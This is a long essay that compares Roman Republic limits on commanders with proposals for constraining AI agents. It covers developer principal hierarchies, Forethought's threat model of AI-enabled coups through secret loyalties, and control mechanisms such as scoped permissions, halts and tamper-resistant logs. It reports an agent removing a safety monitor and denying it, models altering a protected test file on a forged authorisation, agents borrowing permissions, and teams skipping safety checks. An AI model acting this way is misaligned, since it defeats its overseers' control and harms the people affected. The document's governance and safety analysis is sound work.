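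Thomas Gray and Daniel Smith provide evidence that Roman voters made real choices. They found that praetors stationed in Rome were more likely to reach high office later than those stationed elsewhere, but only if the city flooded during their year. Voters apparently rewarded men they had seen handle a disaster. If a few families had fixed the elections in advance, floods should have made no difference.

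Matsusaka scored both states himself, however, and could answer only 46 of the Economist index's 60 questions. He counts 460 years, including two centuries with very poor evidence, and ignores interruptions such as Sulla's rule. Wealthy citizens controlled 88 of the 193 votes in the centuriate assembly. In the tribal assembly, if nobody from a rural tribe turned up, the presiding magistrate could choose men to vote for it. The Republic probably was more democratic than Gelzer believed, but calling it democratic does not explain why it lasted. Voters could make exceptions, which also let them give Pompey and Caesar their long commands.

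### Empire, violence and bad luck

Some explanations attribute the failure of the limits to Rome's expansion. The Republic began as a city of about 35,000 people with 822 square kilometres of territory, by Matsusaka's figures. By the 260s BC it had more than 24,000 square kilometres, and it later acquired provinces as far away as Spain and Syria. Distance put commanders beyond the reach of tribunes, and rich provinces gave them the means to pay their troops.

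Empire cannot be the whole explanation, because Rome had an overseas province for 153 years before Sulla first marched on the city. Expansion made the old limits harder to keep and the rewards for breaking them larger, but the Romans could still choose how to respond. For example, they could have elected more praetors to govern the new provinces.

Political violence fits the timing of the collapse better. It escalated from the killings of 133 and 121 BC to the march on Rome in 88, as opponents copied each other's methods. Once losing a political dispute could mean death or exile, it became more dangerous to leave office on time or to veto a popular bill.

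But the Republic had survived riots before. Brennan cites a report that in the third century BC Marcus Rutilius stirred up a crowd so violent that senators fled to the Capitol. The later violence also needs explaining. In 133 BC it followed a deadlock between two tribunes, which Roman law provided no good way to resolve.

Erich Gruen gives chance a much larger role in *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic* (1974). He argues that the institutions still worked reasonably well in the 50s BC and that civil war destroyed them, rather than resulting from their decay. In 50 BC the senate voted overwhelmingly for both Caesar and Pompey to disarm, which is good evidence that most senators wanted peace.

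Cicero too thought the war of 49 BC was avoidable. In *Philippic 13*, he said that if Pompey had been a little less inflexible and Caesar much less greedy, the Romans could have had a stable peace and "some remnants of a commonwealth". The word "remnants" suggests he did not think the Republic was healthy. He also named two earlier chances for peace, between Cinna and Octavius in 87 and between Sulla and Scipio in 83.

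These repeated failures weaken the argument from chance. Suppose each of the confrontations of 88, 87, 83 and 49 BC had a generous 80% chance of ending peacefully. The chance that all four would do so is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%, so at least one war would have been more likely than not, even though each could have been bad luck. Chance can explain why the Republic fell to Caesar in 49 BC much better than it can explain why Romans repeatedly had to rely on rival generals to be reasonable.

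Competition among nobles, backed by the senate's control of commands, was probably the main reason the limits held. They failed after empire made commands more valuable, voters began granting them for long terms, which took away the senate's yearly decision over them, and violence made it dangerous to lose.

### What each limit needed

Matsusaka ends by asking whether the Republic fell because the Romans abandoned the institutions that had stabilised it, or because those institutions could not meet new challenges. The answer differs from one limit to another.

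| Limit | What it needed in order to work | When it worked | When that condition failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Someone other than the commander to define it, and a commander who feared punishment for leaving it | 171 BC | 49 BC |
| Equal colleague | A colleague who could object in public without being attacked | 95 BC | 59 BC |
| Tribune's veto | At least one tribune willing to object, and secure in his office if he did | 178 BC | 133 and 67 BC |
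| One-year term | An available successor, and a body able and willing to send him | Most years before 146 BC | 55 BC |
| Stated emergency mandate | A task that others could see was finished, and officers who could still object | 363 BC | 82 BC |
| Trial after office | A man who came home without an army, and a court he could not intimidate or overrule | 171 BC | 82 BC |

The Romans abandoned the emergency mandate more clearly than any other limit. Sulla revived the dictator's title without the narrow task that had made the old office safe. The one-year term failed partly because distant wars put it under pressure, but senators made the problem worse by refusing to add praetors, and voters chose to grant five-year commands.

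The assigned task and the later trial worked on a commander who, like Cassius Longinus in 171 BC, wanted to return to Rome and live there as a respected senator. They had been inadequate from the start against a commander who was prepared to return at the head of his army, and the Romans never found a way to stop such a man except by raising another army.

All six limits depended on other people to enforce them. Even the one-year term was only partly automatic, since its end did not by itself bring a commander home. The enforcers also had to be safe from the man they were restraining, and the protections for colleagues and tribunes failed first.

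The limits also depended on each other. The five-year commands of 55 BC weakened both the one-year term and the threat of a trial. The six limits therefore gave less protection than they seemed to, because a single vote could weaken several of them.

### What one republic can show

For more than two centuries after the first extended command, Roman generals gave up their armies although Rome had no police force and no written constitution, which proves that such an arrangement is possible. Scipio Africanus's career also shows that long command does not always make a general dangerous, and the vote of 133 BC shows that a legal right to veto is not enough to make a veto work.

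We cannot tell from the Roman record how much each limit contributed. From about 300 to 133 BC the Romans had equal colleagues, vetoes, short terms and assigned tasks all at once, so we never see how the system would have worked without one of them. Even the order in which the limits failed is poor evidence of their importance, since ambitious men presumably attacked whichever one was in their way.

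To separate the effects of these limits, we would need to compare Rome with republics that had only some of them. According to Matsusaka, Athens filled most offices by lot, for one year, with boards that usually had ten or more members, but it elected its generals and let them serve repeated terms. Its democracy ended in 322 BC after a defeat by Macedon, not because one of its own generals marched on the city. A ban on re-electing commanders may therefore matter less than Roman history suggests. But Athens was also much smaller, and its generals did not govern distant provinces for years, so one comparison is not enough. Venice, which elected its doges for life, would be another good test of the one-year term.

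How long a republic lasted is also a crude measure. Most of the democracies in Matsusaka's comparison still exist, so we don't know how long they will last. By his dates, the United States would have to last until 2241 to equal Rome. We would also have to separate states that fell to foreign enemies from those that collapsed from within, as Polybius did.

Gaps in the ancient evidence will limit any such study. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, a recent book on how constitutions emerge and endure uses Athens as its main example and fills such gaps with a model of decision-making. A model can test whether an explanation is consistent, but we would need more cases to learn whether short terms or multiple vetoes usually help a republic survive.

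## Whom AI systems answer to today

The soldiers whom Sulla and Cinna addressed had to decide for themselves which commander was entitled to their obedience. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems must settle a similar question in advance, because they train a system to follow some people's instructions and not others'. The answer matters more as businesses and governments use AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions.

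Developers design an AI system to give weight to instructions from certain people or bodies, called its principals. Suppose an airline builds a customer-service agent on Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic. Anthropic, the airline and the passenger typing a question are all principals. If the passenger forwards an email from a hotel that contains an order to send his passport number to some address, the agent should treat the order as information about the email and not obey it, because the hotel is not a principal.

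Principals can want different things, so developers rank them.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) is Anthropic's main description of how Claude should behave, and the company also uses it in training. Claude's three kinds of principal are Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers who build products on Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order is not strict. For example, an operator can limit the subjects Claude discusses but cannot turn Claude against a user's basic interests. Claude should also refuse if Anthropic asks for something seriously unethical, and should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

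The constitution distinguishes Anthropic from the people who work there. If principals disagree about safety, Anthropic settles the disagreement through its official decision-making processes. It justifies this on the grounds that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not that it has any special wisdom. It also reasons that a model that chose a different overseer for itself would already be behaving dangerously.

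If Claude has strong evidence that someone has compromised this chain of authority, it should withdraw its help and become passive. This could happen if a thief stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, or if someone at Anthropic tried to train the model without authorisation. Claude should do the same if the official processes themselves involve extreme misconduct. In all these cases, it should still not deceive anyone, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained.

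This cautious rule is mostly sensible, because a model that wrongly decides its overseers are illegitimate does far less damage by stopping work than by fighting them. But a thief with time and skill could retrain a passive model to obey him, so passivity protects best against someone who needs the model's help immediately. Claude may also find it hard to tell when the rule applies, because it often sees only text, and an instruction that passed every internal review can look exactly like one from an executive who skipped them.

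Anthropic also forbids Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control. This is one of a few hard constraints, which no instruction or argument can override. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, quotes a related passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

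In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge whether power is legitimate. It should consider how someone is gaining it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. Winning votes or building a better product would normally be acceptable, while fraud or evading a constitutional limit would not. The hard constraint covers only Claude's own actions, so it does not require Claude to stop a coup.

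A critique in Lawfare objects that the word "constitution" lends a corporate product the authority of public law, and that Anthropic keeps ultimate authority over the other principals. The criticism is fair, since Anthropic writes the limits on its own power and can revise them. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the commentator Mowshowitz thinks it is much too early to make the document hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft and will need correcting. That is reasonable, but for now the protection against Anthropic's leaders depends partly on a text the company can change.

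### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), each instruction has an authority level, and the model should prioritize instructions with higher authority when they conflict with others. The company calls this the chain of command.

| Level | Source of the instruction | Who can set it aside in a conversation |
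|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI | Neither developers nor users |
| Developer | The business or programmer building a product | OpenAI, through a higher-level rule |
| User | The person using the product, or a default in the Spec | The user, by asking explicitly, within the higher-level rules |
| Guideline | A weaker default in the Spec, such as one about tone | The user or developer, even by implication |

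On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation, and that it means understanding what people want instead of following their words literally.

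The ranking of principals changed much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier version and found the chain of command fundamentally the same. The Spec is still the only source of root-level instructions.

This gives OpenAI its own way of separating an office from the person who holds it. An executive cannot create a root-level rule by typing an order to the model, because such rules have to be in the Spec. OpenAI says that any employee may propose a change and a broad group from across the company approves the final text. However, someone who secretly altered the training could bypass this procedure, since a model's behaviour depends on its training, whatever the published Spec contains.

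In the October version, OpenAI also tries to stop the model from governing on its principals' behalf. It warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", or what a future society should choose. The model, which the Spec now calls GPT, may point out consequences that a person has overlooked, but the person decides. OpenAI applies the same approach to its own instructions. GPT should also support attempts to correct it or shut it down, report signs that its oversight has failed, and not evade a prohibition by delegating the forbidden work.

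To guard against seizures of power, OpenAI relies more on promises about its own conduct. The red-line principles in its *Model Spec* (2025) commit the company to keeping humanity in control of AI and to not letting anyone use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged in October 2026. They would protect least if OpenAI's own leaders broke them. The Spec's hard rules against breaking the law are a useful second defence, since most coups are illegal.

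### Why an AI workforce could help its commander seize power

A leader who tries to seize power has always needed many soldiers to follow his orders and officials to carry out his policies, and enough refusals can stop him. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. They are concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can replace soldiers and civil servants.

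Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a coup needs 20 officers and each has an 80% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1%. Now suppose that 20 copies of one AI model replace them, each with an 80% chance of obeying. The copies have had the same training and may all respond to the order in the same way, so the chance that all 20 obey could be close to 80%.

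Real officers do not decide independently. Forethought observes that soldiers in mature democracies stay loyal to their institutions and expect others to do the same, so a few defections could change many minds. The calculation therefore exaggerates how safe a human army is, but an army of identical systems would still be dangerous because its behavior would depend on one set of training decisions.

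Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors. The first is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to an institution's leader. A head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to demand that military systems obey him. In one of their scenarios, officials hurry to deploy robots during a confrontation with a rival country. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority, and the robots sometimes obey his illegal orders.

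The second risk factor is secret loyalty. An AI system might appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. The head of an AI company could order systems that already obey him to make their successors secretly loyal to him, and an army might eventually buy one of those successors. In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent system unnoticed, because the work still needed many skilled people. Automating AI research would reduce the number needed.

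The third is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A few executives or officials might control systems far better at planning, persuasion or hacking than anything available to their opponents. They could use these to take over military systems that others had built, even ones with no hidden loyalties and a sound chain of command.

The three factors can reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI researchers could use them to plant secret loyalties that outside inspectors, working with weaker systems, would miss. The least certain part of the argument is how hard this would be. Forethought accepts that detection methods will improve too, and nobody can yet know whether concealment or detection will have the advantage.

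### What Forethought would do about it

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to include rules against helping with coups in their model specifications and their contracts with governments. Independent teams should test whether models follow the rules, and auditors should check the models, training data and training code for secret loyalties. Security should be strong enough to stop a company's senior executives from removing the safeguards. Developers should also disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and give several independent institutions access to the best systems.

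Forethought recommends that governments require these measures by law or through their purchasing. It also recommends that armed forces buy AI systems from more than one supplier, that government systems not serve partisan interests, and that no single person direct enough military systems to carry out a coup. It advises governments not to merge AI development into one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

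A determined leader could undo many of these measures on his way to power, as Forethought concedes. The most useful measures are therefore those he cannot remove alone, such as government oversight of a company or contract terms enforced by technical controls. However, giving more institutions access to an extremely capable hacking system creates more places from which someone could steal or misuse it.

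### Agents that follow the law

Another proposal would use the law to limit what any principal can have an AI agent do. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The agents would be loyal to their principals only within those bounds. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without them "AI henchmen".

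Older proposals of this kind usually involved translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts. They suggest that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, much as it does on corporations, which aren't human either. An agent could have legal duties without any legal rights.

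The case for AI agents that refuse illegal orders is strongest where punishment is weak. A human official who receives an illegal order may refuse because he could go to prison, but prison does not deter software. Punishing the person who gave the order may also come too late, or be impossible if he now controls the courts. An agent's refusal can prevent the illegal act without relying on a later trial.

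The proposal leaves some cases uncovered even when the law is clear. In another scenario from Forethought's study, a company trains the AI systems that do its engineering to follow any legal instruction, and its managers reject further ethical limits because such limits would reduce productivity. The systems comply with instructions that are unethical but legal, possibly including an instruction to insert secret loyalties into the next generation of systems. Another problem is that many crimes depend on what a person knew or intended, and lawyers have no settled way to apply such tests to an AI agent.

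Cases where the law is disputed are harder. A president might order an agency's AI systems to withhold money that the legislature has voted to spend. His lawyers say the order is legal, the legislature's lawyers disagree, and no court has ruled. If the systems accept the president's interpretation, they hardly restrain him. If they rely on their own, the company that trained them gains great influence over constitutional law. They could wait for a court to rule, but the money would stay withheld in the meantime, as the president wanted.

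Courts are still the best final interpreters in most cases, because they are public and independent of the person giving the orders. An agent needs a rule for the time before a court decides. It could refuse any disputed act that would be hard to reverse, such as arresting legislators, and continue with routine work. This rule would not resolve the budget dispute, but it would cover the most dangerous cases. It would also fail if judges contradicted each other or the ruler had replaced them.

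A ruler can also change the law. If a legislature under the ruler's control cancels elections and makes opposition a crime, an agent that follows current law will help enforce the new rules. Developers could have the agent follow the laws in force when they trained it, but it would then resist legitimate reforms too, and the developers would in effect have chosen a permanent legal code. Giving special weight to constitutional law helps where constitutions are hard to amend, at least until a ruler controls the amendment process.

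Anthropic's constitution addresses this by letting Claude consider what checks and balances are for, such as preventing powerful people from entrenching themselves or escaping accountability, even where the law no longer requires those checks. This covers the captive legislature better than a purely legal rule, but the model must then make a political judgement that honest people could dispute. Law, with a narrow additional ban on helping anyone seize power, is probably the better guide for everyday work, because limiting the ban to flagrant cases leaves the model much less to decide.

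### Written rules and trained behaviour

All these proposals assume that developers can make a model behave as they intend, which they cannot yet do reliably. A specification describes the behaviour they want, and training only makes it more likely. Constantin reports that OpenAI admitted in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. The week before, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

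OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap. Training can lag behind a revision of the Spec, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of current models. Training can also accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec, and it cannot cover every situation people will create. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. This last problem is the most worrying for a rule about coups, because developers can only simulate a coup in training.

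Testing helps, but it cannot rule out rare failures. A model that would help with 0.3% of attempts to seize power still has about a 5% chance of refusing in all 1,000 simulated attempts, since 0.997<sup>1000</sup> is roughly 0.05. This estimate applies to real attempts only if the tests resemble them and the model behaves the same way when it can tell that it is being tested.

The online edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its ideals. It applies only to Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it. This exception matters because an army or intelligence agency might well want a specialised model. Anyone relying on the ban on helping to seize power would need to know which rules apply to the model the government has bought.

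Outsiders have begun to examine how well a developer can support its claims about its models' behaviour. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an unredacted copy of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of Anthropic's models (METR, 2026). In August, Anthropic published a broader risk report that raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The company said the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating.

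Even a well-supported low rating does not cover all of the danger of coups. Forethought points out that developers could make a system pursue the aims they intended, and that those aims could be one person's. If a company's leaders trained a model to obey them in a coup, a search for unintended aims might find nothing wrong, because the model would be doing what its developers wanted.

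## Which Roman limits would work for AI systems

An AI system can resemble a Roman soldier, who receives orders and has to know whose orders count. It can also resemble a magistrate if it has powers of its own that someone has to limit, such as permission to spend money or alter files. Many systems resemble both. An agent that runs a ministry's payments, for example, takes instructions from officials but may also direct fifty other agents.

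The United States armed forces make a similar distinction in their oaths. The Bulwark's *What Americans Should Understand About the Military Disobeying Illegal Orders* explains that enlisted soldiers promise to obey the chain of command, although they may not carry out an unlawful order. Officers swear to support the Constitution and do not promise to obey the president. If an army of AI systems were built on the enlisted oath, it would rely on human officers to recognise most illegal orders, and that safeguard would be lost if AI replaced the officers too.

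Researchers have proposed counterparts to most of the Roman limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how to control what agents may do. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests rules for governments. Neither relies on Roman history. The comparisons with Rome, the invented examples and the judgements about how each limit would fail are new to this report, and nobody has tested them on a real system.

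| Roman limit | Counterpart for an AI system | Where the counterpart comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Permission to do one job | Surapani and colleagues |
| Equal colleague | Joint approval of important actions | Forethought |
| Tribune's veto | A power to halt the system but not to direct it | Forethought, for some military orders |
| One-year term | Authority that lapses unless someone renews it | Surapani and colleagues |
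| Dictator's mandate | Extra powers for an emergency that someone else declares | New analysis |
| Trial after office | Records that the system cannot alter | Surapani and colleagues |

### The assigned task

A consul was supposed to stay within his provincia, and an AI agent's permission can be similarly narrow. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. That agent permits a second agent to spend up to $1,500 on this flight and nothing else. The second agent finds a fare of $847, and before it can pay, a separate program checks the amount, the destination and the card.

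The check has to be separate from the model because the model's own judgement is not a reliable barrier. Text in a web page or an email can divert a model from its task, but it has no effect on a program that only compares two numbers. The senate had no such check to stop Cassius Longinus when he marched out of Italy.

The permission works only if someone other than the agent defines the task precisely enough for a program to check. People usually give agents a goal instead, such as sorting out a queue of complaints, and leave them to work out the steps.

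The most likely failure is a series of permitted steps that produces a forbidden result. An agent with permission to read a confidential file and permission to send email can use both to leak the file. In the work they reviewed, Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that kept the combined effect of an agent's actions within its original task.

An agent can also borrow permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent without permission to do something can ask another agent that has it. The second agent tends to accept the request as legitimate, because developers generally do not train models to question whoever instructs them. Marcus Helvius similarly fought a battle in Spain with a borrowed legion.

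A task can also be so broad that it hardly limits anyone, as Pompey's command against the pirates showed. For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests limiting how much force one person can command and where the weapons can operate. A boundary around the capital would work like Rome's pomerium. That boundary would be safer in a statute. The only current American rule for such weapons is a Defense Department directive, which the government could withdraw at any time.

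### Colleagues who are copies

A Roman consul could act alone unless his colleague objected. Forethought suggests a stricter rule for military AI, under which an order might need approval from several high-ranking officials. Joint approval suits actions that are hard to undo, such as firing a weapon, but it would make routine work very slow.

Requiring a second approval also works only if the people approving are independent. If the same president can dismiss both officials, having two is not much better than having one. An organisation might try to save time by letting a second AI system approve what the first one does, but a copy of the same model would be a poor check on the first.

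*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared the errors small models made in rough numerical estimates. The correlation between errors (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) was 0.73 to 0.91 when the same model answered twice, and 0.37 to 0.60 between different models. Retraining a model also adds little independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two AI judges trained from the same base model with different random starting points, and found that adding the second was worth only 0.11 of an extra independent judge.

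Even a panel of different models provides fewer independent judgments than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones. The formula is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, in this case 0.391. At the same correlation, ninety judges would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones, and no panel could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

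Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different developers. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested an auditor from a different model family and found it no more independent. People seem to make more independent colleagues. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, while the errors of three older models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77.

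These studies measured honest mistakes, not disloyalty. If an executive secretly trained one company's model to obey him, a rival's model would not share that loyalty unless someone had corrupted it too. Using separate suppliers may therefore protect better against betrayal than against error.

Copies do not always act identically. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave groups of nine agents eight jobs to share. With one model, groups completed 7.25 jobs on average when each agent received a different number in its instructions, and 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Giving copies different numbers helps them divide up work, but it doesn't give them independent judgement.

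### When every agent leaves it to another

Copies of one model can also behave worse as a team than one copy does alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Anthropic model and were supposed to cooperate.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average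 would be $1,445.

The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two weaker models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, though. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

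The teams on the sepsis task tested the finished program less often than single agents did and were less likely to fix it when they found it would harm patients. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the work. Differences in testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The evidence from the news task was weaker, since these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

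The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements at the start and name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with ordinary teams. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety.

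These agents faced no crowd like the one that frightened seven Roman tribunes into silence in 67 BC. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams of other companies' models may behave differently. Still, the results are a good reason to give one agent an explicit duty to check, while letting the others object. A safety lead that is a copy of the other agents may miss what they miss, so a person or a different model should also check the most dangerous decisions.

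### A power to stop and nothing more

A tribune could block a consul but could not command his army. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that two companies' systems could share control of each military robot, with one operating it and the other able to shut it down. If the second system could do nothing else, someone who corrupted that system could disable the robot but not use it to attack anyone.

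The halt has to work without the cooperation of the system it stops, and whoever can use it has to be protected from the person giving the orders. The Romans failed to give Octavius that protection, so a commander should have no say in who can halt his systems.

A halt is most likely to fail by stopping the systems that would oppose a conspirator while his own keep running. Davidson points out that a conspirator does not need every military system. If 10% secretly obeyed him and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% could win unopposed. A halt should therefore reach every system that could attack, while letting guards outside a parliament stay at their posts.

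### Authority that runs out

A Roman magistrate's one-year term ended whether or not anyone dared to object. Similarly, if an AI system's permissions expire unless someone renews them, even a frightened supervisor can end them by doing nothing. Surapani and colleagues want permissions to depend on the task's progress as well as the date, since an action that was valid as the first step may not be valid as the fiftieth.

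Fixed terms can also help an AI soldier decide whom to obey. If an official's credentials lapse on the last day of his term, the systems under him can stop taking his orders without judging his character.

But authority can outlast the term. Roman commanders kept their imperium until they came home, and an agent's helpers may keep running on permissions it gave them before its own expired. Surapani and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

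The most likely failure of fixed terms is automatic renewal. Suppose a company runs 2,000 agents and reviews each one every week. A single reviewer working 40 hours a week would have 1.2 minutes per agent and would probably soon approve everything. Longer terms would give the reviewer more time, but they would also let a mistake last longer.

A replacement also has to be available. After 146 BC the Romans extended commands partly because they had too few praetors to send, and a ministry whose records only one company's system could manage would have the same problem. A rival supplier ready to take over could partly serve as the check that ambitious praetors once provided, since it would have a commercial reason to point out the current system's faults.

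### An emergency that someone else declares

Some emergencies leave no time for joint approval. Suppose a cyberattack is shutting down hospitals, and the only AI system fast enough to stop it normally needs approval before disconnecting a network. A modern version of the Roman dictatorship would temporarily let the system act without approval.

On the Roman model, neither the system nor its operator could declare the emergency. A separate official would state the task, list the extra powers and set a limit of perhaps 72 hours. The usual supervisors could still halt the system. The extra powers would end once the hospitals were working again, even if time remained.

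An AI system's authority can end with its task only if outsiders can tell when the task is finished. Anyone can check whether a hospital's computers work, but a mandate to "restore security" would be as open-ended as Sulla's.

The most likely failure is that the official relies on the system's own reports to decide whether there is an emergency and when it is over. The system would then in effect be appointing itself, so the official should ask the hospitals directly. Repeated extensions are another danger. Forethought thinks a crisis would probably prompt any government-led AI project, and recommends planning for one in advance, with sunset clauses that end its authority on a fixed date.

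### Records and later trials

A Roman governor had reason to fear a trial after he came home. Prison would not deter an AI system, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that other penalties, such as disabling an agent or confiscating its assets, are hard to design. A trial can still deter the people who give an AI system orders, if someone can prove what they ordered.

An ordinary computer log is easy to alter. In a tamper-resistant log, each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. Anyone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so somebody outside the organisation needs to keep a copy.

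Many organisations are far from this standard. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but many agents do not count as high-risk. Forethought reports that government contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping any data. It proposes making the logs official federal records and automatically reporting suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee.

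Even a perfect log can prove only that someone's digital key was used to approve a task, not that the key's owner intended everything the agent then did, so a defendant could blame the agent.

Davidson also suggests depositing a copy of each model with a safe custodian, so that investigators could search it for secret loyalties a few years later with better methods. Like a Roman trial, this would examine a powerful person's conduct after the event, and the main weakness of both is that someone who has already seized power can escape them. Sulla had his acts ratified once he had won, and a successful conspirator could seize the stored models or close the court. Records therefore deter ordinary abuse much better than they deter someone who expects his coup to succeed.

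### Two officials with valid credentials

Suppose a country's defence ministry has an AI workforce that delivers supplies, guards public buildings and flies drones. Adams has a lawful one-year appointment to command it. One morning she formally suspends parliament because armed men are outside. Later that day, parliament votes to give the command to Baker. Adams says the vote is void, and Baker says Adams exaggerated the danger to avoid losing the vote. Adams orders the systems to occupy the parliament building, and Baker orders them to arrest Adams.

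The dispute is modelled on the one between Sulla and Marius in 88 BC, except that both officials have digital credentials. Adams received hers from the appointments office, and Baker his from the clerk of parliament. A computer can confirm that both credentials are genuine, but that does not settle which one is valid.

A model that reads a claim of authority as ordinary text can have trouble detecting a forgery. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave three models software repairs that they could not complete without altering a protected test file. In some runs, the models received a forged message permitting the change. Claude Fable 5.1 never altered the file. GPT-5.6 Sol altered it in two of seven runs when it had a full set of editing tools. Gemini 3.8 Flash altered it once, under different instructions, and reversed the change at its next step. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest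 that a separate program should verify credentials.

Today's assistants are also poorly prepared for real disputes. The review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) found that following one user's instructions gives a system little basis for choosing between people with different authority. The table compares four rules that the defence ministry could adopt.

| Rule | If the vote was free | If armed men forced the vote | How someone could exploit the rule |
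|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the incumbent | Adams wrongly keeps the command | Adams rightly keeps the command | Dispute every dismissal |
| Obey the latest enactment | Baker rightly takes over | Baker wrongly takes over | Control parliament for an hour |
| Pause | Baker has to wait | Neither of them can use the systems | Start a dispute, then use other forces |
| Defer to a named court | Baker takes over after a ruling | Adams keeps the command after a ruling | Delay, intimidate or replace the judges |

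Rules to obey the incumbent or the latest enactment are quick to apply but easy to exploit. If nine in ten disputed votes were free of coercion, obeying the latest enactment would be right 90% of the time. That figure would probably fall once ambitious people realised that controlling parliament for an hour was enough to win an army.

AI systems that pause avoid backing the wrong person, but the pause may still decide the outcome. If the armed men outside parliament support Baker, they can win while the systems wait.

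A court is the best choice if it is independent and can rule quickly. Rome had no court that could have settled the dispute between Sulla and Marius. The law should name the court in advance, with a substitute and a deadline, or the two sides will argue about those as well. Forethought admits that it is unclear how AI systems should interpret the law when parties make contradictory claims.

In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that a system could predict how Supreme Court judges would decide if they were acting in good faith, even if the real judges had joined a coup. But relying on the prediction would replace the judges' judgement with the model's, and honest lawyers might well disagree with it, so it should be a last resort.

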